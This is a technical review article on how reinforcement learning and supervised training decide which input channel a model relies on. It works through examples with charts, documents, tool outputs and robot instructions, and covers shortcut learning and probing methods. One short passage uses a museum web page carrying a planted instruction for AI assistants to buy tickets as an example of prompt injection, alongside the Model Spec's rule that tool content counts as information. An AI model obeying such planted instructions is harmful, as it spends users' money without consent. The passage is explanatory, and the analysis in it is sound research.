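# Which Input a Model Learns to Rely On When More Than One Can Earn the Reward

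## What does it mean for reward to be earnable from two inputs?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In many training tasks, more than one source of information can lead to the right answer. For example, the wording of a question about a chart may give the answer away, or the model may already know the answer to a question about a document. The right answer earns the reward whichever source the model uses, so a model can score well in training while learning to rely on a source its designers did not have in mind.

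An *input channel* is one distinguishable source of information that a model receives or holds: the text of a question, an image, a retrieved document, the output of a tool, or the model's own memory. Researchers call that memory parametric knowledge, because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *intended channel* is the one the designers want the answer to depend on. Three pairs of channels recur in the research:

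- **Text and image.** A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Asked in which year smartphones began to outsell simpler phones, it can read the chart or go by what the question suggests.
- **Memory and document.** A model with a scientific paper in its prompt can take the answer from the paper or from what it remembers of the subject.
- **Prompt and tool output.** A model with a calculator can use the number that the calculator returns, or work out a number from the prompt and ignore the tool.

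*Reliance* on a channel is how much the answer changes when only that channel's content changes. Accuracy alone is not enough to measure reliance, so tests of it change one channel at a time. A *shortcut* is a way of earning the reward that bypasses the intended channel and fails when the channels disagree.

### Rewards that score only the answer

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with a process reward, which also scores the intermediate steps, and notes that outcome rewards are simple to implement and scale efficiently. Today they are most often used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that kept the existing recipe for learning from human feedback but replaced the learned scoring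 model with a checking function. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, then showed how much such a reward could improve a language model at mathematics and code. They rewarded correct answers, added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, and deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained.

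*HopChain* (2026) writes out the objective for vision-language models:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(I,q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,q)}\big[R(o,a)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the correct answer and $o$ the model's response. The *policy* $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, given the input. $R(o,a)$ is 1 if the response matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

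The policy takes the image as input, but $R$ does not. For a given response, the reward would be the same if the image were blank. The image affects the training signal only by changing which responses the policy produces, and therefore how often they are right. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, call this kind of reward "modality-agnostic". Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Reward, Different Skills* that "an image in the prompt is not an image in the learning signal". Tools raise the same difficulty. According to *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), most RLVR methods reward only the outcome, which makes it hard to constrain how a model uses its tools on the way to an answer.

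### One group of answers

Much of the work on images and documents uses a particular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers from the current model and scores each one against the rest. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16, and Ye and colleagues groups of five. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

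$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. To keep the model from changing too quickly, it also caps how much any single update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose a chart shows yearly rainfall in several cities, the question asks which city had the most, and GRPO samples four answers. The first comes from reading the tallest bar. The second comes from ignoring the chart and naming a city well known for rain, which happens to be right. The third comes from reading the chart but mistaking one bar for another, and the fourth is a wrong guess. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and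 −1. The update therefore encourages the lucky guess as much as the correct reading, and it discourages the third answer as much as the wrong guess, even though the third answer used the intended input. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that when an answer based on invented visual detail is correct, the update reinforces both the answer and the reasoning that produced it.

If all four answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, so the group provides no training signal about correctness. If all four answers came from the wording, the update does not push the model towards using the chart. The advantages are also 0 when every answer is wrong, so the model learns nothing about the chart from a task on which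 it never succeeds.

Ye and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model answers a given question correctly with probability $p$, and the $G$ answers are independent, that probability is

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

When rewards are compared within a group of sampled answers, correctness provides a training signal only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. For groups of five, the probability of this is about 0.94 when the model is right half the time and about 0.23 when it is right 95% of the time. A model that already gets a question right from the question's wording will therefore seldom receive any correctness signal on it.

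### Preference pairs and teachers

Many qualities of an answer have no program to check them. For these, developers collect preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. A *reward model* is a model trained on such pairs to score responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For an input $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

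$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie and falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. The score of a response now comes from the policy's own probabilities. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ for the input $x$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The score is

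$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference copy. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big]$$ The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference copy.

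Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write the same loss for vision-language models by letting $x$ contain both an image and a question. Both responses in a pair share the same image and question, so any part of the score that depends only on those two cancels in the subtraction. The loss also has no term that compares a single response under two different images. If preferred responses tend to make more plausible claims than rejected ones, a model can lower this loss a good deal by learning what sounds plausible.

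Distillation trains a student model to match a stronger teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher provides its probabilities for the next word or word fragment at each point in that answer. This signal is much denser than a single 0 or 1 at the end, but it still comes from one document or image at a time, which matters more than its density.

### One data set

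A model can earn more reward from an input its designers didn't intend it to rely on. Suppose they want it to answer 100 questions by reading charts, but the wording alone is enough to answer 90 of them. Suppose also that the model reads charts correctly 80% of the time, whatever the question. A policy that uses only the wording earns an average reward of 0.90, ignoring lucky guesses on the other ten, while a policy that uses only the chart earns 0.80.

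A third policy does better than both. It follows the wording when the wording determines the answer and reads the chart on the remaining ten questions, for an average of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98. The three policies perform differently on new questions whose wording is uninformative, and they differ in another way on questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

| Policy | Training reward | New questions, wording uninformative | New questions, wording misleading |
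|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Chart only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wording first, then chart | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 |

The policy that scores best on the training set can read charts as well as the model ever could. A test with uninformative wording would not distinguish it from the policy the designers wanted, because it fails only where the wording and the chart conflict.

### When the channels agree on every example

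In that data set, the shortcut earns more reward. A different problem arises when neither input earns more than the other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The first is a structural conflict, in which the best possible score on the training data requires the unwanted feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, which the picture of the skin might not contain, so a model that ignored them would score worse. The chart example is similar, except that the shortcut earns more only because the model doesn't yet read charts accurately enough. A model that read charts correctly 95% of the time would earn more from the charts alone than from the wording alone.

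The other case is *underspecification*, in which a training procedure could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Suppose the wording alone is enough to answer all 100 questions correctly, and the model also reads every chart correctly. Both policies now earn 1.00, and a larger test set of the same kind cannot separate them because the channels agree there too. Something other than the reward must determine which policy the model learns, and D'Amour and colleagues found that even the random seed can change the outcome. Repeating the training can therefore help distinguish the two cases, since a structural conflict should produce the same defect in every run, whereas underspecified runs match on the ordinary test and diverge on tests designed to probe them.

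Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels were each enough to classify these pictures. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

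*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each training question appears with only one document, any policy that answers from the documents has the same training loss as some policy that sees only the questions. The second policy gives, for each question, the same probabilities that the first gave with the document present, which is always possible because each question has a single document. The result holds both for imitation of a teacher's reasoning and for scores on final answers, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the policy that uses the documents. The two policies differ only when someone changes the document. The second policy may be no more than a lookup table, so the proof does not show that training will find it or that it would work on new questions.

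A second argument in the same paper covers models that use both channels at once. Suppose memory adds $u$ to the log-odds of answer A, and the document adds $v$ to the log-odds of whichever answer it supports. When the document supports A, the model gives A probability $\sigma(u+v)$, so the loss depends only on $u+v$. A model with $u=3$ and $v=1$ and a model with $u=1$ and $v=3$ both give A 98%. If the document changes to support the other answer, the probability of A becomes $\sigma(u-v)$, which is 88% for the model with $u=3$ and 12% for the model with $u=1$.

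The *redundancy* of two inputs is the degree to which they point to the same answer in the training data. When they are fully redundant, a model earns the same reward using either one. Otherwise, using one rather than the other can change the reward only on examples where they disagree or where one doesn't indicate an answer.

### Evidence and authority

A channel can also influence a model by containing instructions. Suppose a model retrieves a museum's web page that gives the closing time as 18:00 and contains an instruction for AI assistants to buy two tickets. If the model reports 18:00, it has relied on the page as evidence, but if it follows the instruction and buys the tickets, it has treated the page as an authority.

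OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction an authority level and uses these levels to resolve conflicts. The version that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* ranks the platform first, then the developer, the user and tools. Instructions inside quoted text, attached files or tool outputs count only as information by default. These rules have no bearing on whether the model should believe the closing time, since a tool can rank last and still supply the best evidence in the prompt. The problem of reward earnable from two inputs concerns which input the answer depends on as evidence, regardless of whose instructions take priority.

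A channel can be "intended" and still be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". A shop that connects a model to its price list wants the list to override any prices the model learned in training. But if the same model is given an anonymous forum post about drug doses, it may be more accurate relying on what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which the image made smaller models less accurate, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that follows its documents more closely will also follow false ones.

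## Why does training settle on one input?

When either of two inputs can earn the reward, which one a model learns to rely on depends on factors such as how often each input is informative, how easily the network can use it, and what the network already knows. Most of the theory comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers, and imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The proofs cover small or idealized networks, so they suggest how a large model might come to rely on one input but don't show that it does.

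### The cost of ignoring an input

A robot policy that receives a camera image and a written instruction could ignore the instruction and act only on the image. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how much this would raise the policy's imitation loss. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. The loss is the average of $-\log_2\pi(a\mid v,\ell)$, which is small when the policy gives the demonstrated action a high probability.

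The derivation uses entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The lowest loss a policy can reach with both inputs is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$, the uncertainty about the action that remains given the scene and the instruction. Without the instruction, the lowest loss is $H(a\mid v)$. The gap is the conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, which measures both how much the instruction reveals about the action and how much the action reveals about the instruction:

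$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The inequality holds because $H(\ell\mid v,a)$ can't be negative. So if the scene leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the instruction, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest possible loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose 95% of scenes allow only one instruction and the other 5% allow two, equally likely. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. If the two instructions call for different actions, a policy that ignores the instruction fails in half of the two-instruction scenes, or 2.5% of the training set. On new scenes that all allow two instructions, the same policy would fail half the time.

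A similar limit applies to rewards. By a standard inequality, guessing the most likely instruction in each scene is wrong at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy that acts on that guess therefore loses at most $\varepsilon/2$ on average, which is 0.025 in the example.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that $\varepsilon$ is small in most robot data sets because of how researchers collect them. Each demonstration contains many camera frames but only one instruction, and demonstrations with different instructions rarely share similar frames. If a drawer is visible, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

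The derivation also applies outside robotics. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* proves that a policy can do without its documents when each question comes with only one document. This is the case where $\varepsilon=0$, because the question then determines the document.

The bound shows that ignoring an input can add little loss, but a policy that uses the instruction still has a loss at least as low as one that ignores it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that training produces the scene-only policy because it is simpler. That conclusion needs a separate argument about how networks learn.

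### One error shared by several cues

In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous because he seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Hans was responding to subtle signals the trainer unknowingly gave, as Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) recount in *Gradient Starvation*. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues treat it as the animal version of shortcut learning.

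An influential account of how animals divide their learning among cues is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a tone predicts an outcome such as food:

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly cue $i$ predicts the outcome, $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the total strength the outcome can support. The part in parentheses is the prediction error. Every cue present on a trial contributes to it, so psychologists often call it a "common error term", as *How common is a common error term* explains.

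Suppose two cues always appear together, with saliences of 0.3 and 0.1, and let $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both be 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the cues gain 0.3 and 0.1 in strength. The error then falls to 0.6, and the next gains are 0.18 and 0.06. The gains keep this three-to-one ratio until the strengths add up to 1, at 0.75 and 0.25. The weaker cue would have reached 1 instead of 0.25 if it had been trained alone.

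This effect is called *overshadowing*. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates it with a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The squirrel learns mainly from the smell, so it doesn't recognize the tree as a source of food when the smell is gone.

*Blocking* occurs when a cue learned earlier prevents a second cue from gaining strength. If the first cue already has a strength of 1 when the second appears beside it, the error is 0, so the second cue gains nothing, however often the two appear together. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how the psychologist Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking helped lead Rescorla and Wagner to calculate one error from all the cues together instead of a separate error for each.

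A partly trained cue only partly blocks a second one. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, gives a formula for cues that share a learning rate $\alpha$. After $n$ trials with the first cue alone, the second gains $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the strength it would otherwise have gained. With $\alpha=0.3$, five earlier trials reduce that gain to 17% of its usual size.

For a linear model trained on squared error, the Rescorla–Wagner rule is gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The rule suggests that when the loss depends only on the sum of the contributions from memory and a document, the order and speed of learning determine how much each contributes.

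A language model's pretraining may resemble the first stage of a blocking experiment. If the model can already predict many answers from the wording of a question, it has little error left from which to learn to use an image. Qiao gives a reason to be cautious about this analogy. He proves that the rule matches how certain linear attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an input, store associations while they process a single input. The match doesn't extend to the slow training of the model's parameters, and softmax attention, which most language models use, shows no blocking in his analysis.

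Experiments with image classifiers partly support the analogy. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how well a texture predicted the correct label early in training. When texture predicted the label well early on, the models did well on similar images but often failed when the texture and the object indicated different labels. When the texture was just as visible but less predictive, they did better on those conflicting images. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images often didn't stop the models from relying on texture if it still predicted the label.

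In one experiment with natural images, however, the benefit of a good start quickly disappeared when the classifier was later trained on data where texture predicted the label. Strict blocking would have protected the earlier learning. One possible explanation is that the classifier still had some error when the useful texture appeared, so learning to use texture could reduce it further.

### Gradient starvation

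Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two labels, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is that probability. When the network gets an example right with 99% confidence, the gradient is therefore a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. If one feature brought the network to 99%, little gradient is left for learning the example's other features.

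Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analyzed a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction contain a second, although either feature is enough to identify the class. If a tenth of the examples contain the rarer feature and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on every example in the class, the network can be at most 72% confident on an input with only the rarer feature. The proof is for a small network and assumes that the data are easy to separate and that each unit responds to only one class from the start.

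They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. They attribute this to brightness being a far more frequent cue than details such as whiskers. But brightness is also much easier to detect, so the test can't separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

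Pezeshki and colleagues later defined starvation by what the network has learned at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and both occur in the same examples, as redundant inputs do. If no example contains both features, neither affects the other.

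Their proof covers two features, two labels and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters. They also trained an ordinary network of 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the two classes, the network relied on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could no longer separate the classes, the network used both positions.

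Replacing the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large outputs did help. In the paper's equations, the usual penalty links the learning of different features, and the new one removes that link. With the new penalty, the network used both coordinates even when a straight line was enough to solve the task. This supports the proposed mechanism, at least in a problem small enough to plot.

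Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can keep the network from fitting noise if the dominant feature remains reliable after training.

### Simplicity bias

A network may also prefer one feature because the rule for using it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In their simplest feature, all positive examples lie on one side of a single threshold. In a more complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate in bands, so a network needs several thresholds to tell them apart.

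To test whether a trained network relied on a feature, researchers shuffled that feature's values among the test examples and left everything else unchanged. Shuffling breaks the connection between the feature and the label but keeps the feature's usual range of values. If accuracy falls to 50% when they shuffle the simple feature and doesn't change when they shuffle all the complex ones, the network relies on the simple feature alone.

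They found this across several types of network. In the most extreme case, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough on its own to classify every example. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to chance, while shuffling all 249 others had no effect on how well it separated the classes. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn.

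A test with images is closer to a choice between input channels. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or truck at the bottom, and the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same class. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The networks could rely on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Trying different learning rates and other training settings didn't change this.

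The networks relied more on the input that earned less on new data. They still reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training examples, perhaps by memorizing those where the noisy feature was wrong. That would have left little error to push them towards the complex features.

A proof for a simpler case, with one threshold feature, one three-band feature and many irrelevant ones, shows that a network with a single hidden layer soon classifies almost perfectly while its weights on the three-band feature stay close to their starting values. The result depends on a particular random starting point, loss function and range of data set sizes. It does not establish whether text is simpler than an image, which depends on the task and on what the network has already learned.

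### Modality competition

Even when two inputs are about equally useful, a small difference at the start of training can determine which one a model learns to rely on. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies a network with a separate encoder for each of two inputs, such as text and images. Each encoder turns its input into features, and the network adds the two sets of features to choose a class. Both encoders start with small random parameters and train together.

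In the paper's model of the data, each input is usually enough to identify the class, but a small fraction of examples have too weak a signal in one input or the other. A network trained on one input alone makes no errors on the training set, learns that input well, and fails on new data mainly when that input's signal is too weak. A network trained on both inputs also makes no training errors, but with high probability at least one of its encoders learns poorly. Which encoder learns poorly depends partly on the random initialization. The stronger input is more likely, but not certain, to be learned better.

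The reason is that early learning speeds up as an encoder improves. Let $\Gamma$ measure how well an encoder has picked up the feature for a class. Early in training, each update is approximately

$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant. Take $q=3$, so that growth is proportional to $\Gamma^2$, and suppose the two encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010 with the same $A$. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1. A 10% lead has become a tenfold lead. After that, the leading encoder accounts for most of the correct answers, and the error that could have trained the other one shrinks.

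This can make training on two inputs worse than training on one. Suppose the first input is inadequate on 1% of examples and the second on 5%, and each encoder is equally likely to win the competition. The theorem then gives the combined network an error rate of about 3%, compared with 1% for a network trained on the first input alone. The competition is also separate for each class, so one network can depend on text for some classes and images for others.

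Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a network to classify items from pictures and text. When they tested the jointly trained image encoder on its own, its accuracy was zero for some classes, including "fabric" and "business", that a network trained only on images could recognize. The theory may explain D'Amour and colleagues' observation that the random seed can change which features a model uses. But it assumes that both encoders start from scratch, and Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it gives each input useful features in advance.

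### When more data changes the choice

If simplicity gives a feature an advantage, a large enough data set might overcome it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where the model predicts poorly. For a model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected length, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

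$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A simple model has a low $L$, but a more accurate one has a low $D$, which matters more as $N$ grows. The best choice switches from the simple model to the complex one at

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

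Suppose a rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The totals are equal at 5,000 examples, so color gives the shorter description for smaller datasets and shape for larger ones.

This formula can be combined with the bound for robot instructions. A policy that ignores the instruction wastes at most $\varepsilon$ bits per example. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and using the instruction adds 1,000 bits to the description, switching to a policy that uses it requires at least 20,000 examples. If the scene always determines the instruction, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and no amount of similar data will cause a switch. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it follows if learning works like compression.

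To test the idea, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color also predicted the answer, though less reliably than its shape. With little data the networks relied mainly on color, and with more data they switched to shape. When color was less reliable, they switched with less data.

More data could also make networks stop relying on the feature the researchers wanted them to use. In another version of the task, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape at intermediate data set sizes and on watermarks at larger ones. More watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks.

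Across all these variations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The researchers estimated a model's description length from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning that model's feature by itself, so in practice a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples. Learning curves for separate features can therefore predict which one a network will rely on, at least in a task built for the purpose. The theory predicts sudden switches because each candidate model uses a different feature, but the real networks changed gradually and used both features around the switching point.

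It is unclear whether compression explains every case. In Shah and colleagues' test with a noisy simple feature, networks relied on that feature even though the training set was large enough for them to learn the complex features when only those were available. Compression could explain this only if the complex features still took too many bits to encode at that data set size.

### From supervised learning to reinforcement learning

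Reinforcement learning (RL) on a pretrained model differs from these settings in two main ways. The model already has abilities and preferences when RL starts, and it learns from its own answers instead of from answers it is given. The theory above doesn't directly cover this case, so much of what follows is inference.

In supervised learning, a correct answer that the model finds unlikely produces a large gradient, whereas in RL, an answthat never appears among the model's samples earns no reward and is not directly reinforced. *ANCORA* (2026) calculates that if one sample in 256 is valid, about 97% of groups of eight contain no valid sample and so produce no gradient. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that rarely reads a chart successfully.

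The signal's strength also depends on how often the model is right. For GRPO, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that a question's gradient scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. This factor is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. The second factor in the gradient is the difference between the average direction that makes right answers more likely and the average direction that makes wrong answers more likely.

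*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" to describe groups of answers that produce no gradient because they all earn the same reward, as happens when a model reliably answers from the wording. The effect resembles starvation under cross-entropy, but it arises because GRPO compares rewards within each group. In one run of a GRPO variant with groups of four, 69% of groups produced no gradient, including groups where every answer was wrong.

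The paper's remedy is to give every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, instead of comparing answers within a group. With groups of four, this raised accuracy by 45.4 percentage points over the GRPO variant. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller: 85.8% with the remedy and 81.7% with the GRPO variant. Most of the gain came from making it easier for the model to reach answers it could already find, and the range of problems it could solve grew only slightly.

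This remedy probably wouldn't move a model to a neglected input. If the model always answers correctly from the wording, each answer now earns +1, and the restored training signal strengthens its reliance on the wording.

A simplified model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model answers from the wording in a share $q$ of its responses and from the chart in the rest, and these earn average rewards of $r_w$ and $r_c$. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of using the wording, the gradient of the average reward $J$ is

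$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=q(1-q)(r_w-r_c)$$

When both inputs earn the same reward, the gradient is 0 on average, though chance differences between samples can still change the mix. When the chart earns more, the gradient pushes the model towards it, but the size of the push depends on how often the model already uses each input. At $q=0.99$, the push is a twenty-fifth of what it is at $q=0.5$.

In this simplified picture, the preference left by pretraining has the same role as a small random lead in modality competition. Pretraining could also make the intended input easier to use. Marty and colleagues suggest that it builds some of the structure of complex features into the model in advance, which would let the model adopt them with less data. By the same reasoning, pretraining that mostly improves a model's use of text could make the wording of a question easier to use than the image, even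 when the image is more informative.

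## How can you tell which input an answer depends on?

Theory can help predict when a model might come to rely on one input, but an experiment is needed to show that a particular model has done so. The result depends on how researchers change the input, so a model that barely seems to use images in one test can seem to depend on them in another.

### Removing a channel

The simplest test is to remove one input and ask the model the same questions again. If its accuracy doesn't drop, the model didn't need that input for those questions. It may still have been using the input, because a model with two good inputs can switch to one when the other is removed.

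The result also depends on the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one subject area and by 77.3 in another.

A missing image is also unlike anything in most training data, so the model may behave strangely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given only the question. A tester who asks for guesses will therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

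Researchers often use a blank or noisy picture instead, but these substitutes aren't interchangeable. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to a set of questions. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it 5% of the time when black covered three-quarters of the image and 81% of the time under heavy noise. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) found that all-black and all-white images produce different internal states, and that noise acts more like a different picture than like no picture.

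One remedy is to try several substitutes for the input. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) used gray, black, noisy and scrambled images, as well as real images from other questions, and all five led to the same conclusions. On questions about horizontal position, a gray image cut accuracy from 82% to 49%, which is about chance. On questions about depth, it raised accuracy from 31% to 45%. The model was using the image for depth too, but badly, so checking only for a fall in accuracy would have missed that reliance.

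### Swapping and editing the content

A tester can also swap in the image from another example and count how many answers change. This avoids the problem of blanks, since every input is still a real picture. A random swap can be too easy to notice, for example when a question about a liver is paired with a picture of a knee. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore includes swaps in which the new image looks similar but has a different correct answer.

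If swapping the image changes the answer, the answer depended on something in the image, though not necessarily the relevant part. A *counterfactual edit* is more specific because it changes one channel just enough to change the correct answer. Lan and colleagues took pictures containing a named object and replaced that object with an unrelated one. The correct answer to "Is the named object there?" became no, but six models still answered yes 27% to 63% of the time.

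Editing can also damage an image in ways that affect the answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erases an object and measures how often the model still reports it. To correct for damage from the edit, it subtracts the model's error rate on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

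It also helps to separate the errors by type. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of counting questions about edited images correctly. Another 84.5% of its answers matched what one would normally expect to see, and only 0.4% were wrong in some other way. These errors don't show whether the model ignored the picture or used it but failed to detect the edit, because both would produce the same answer.

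### Moving information between channels

Another approach is to keep the information the same and change where it appears. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. They wrote a hint either in the question or on the image, and compared accuracy when the hint was right with accuracy when it was wrong. A larger gap means the hint had more influence. The comparison between the two locations is imperfect because a model may find words in an image harder to read than words in a prompt.

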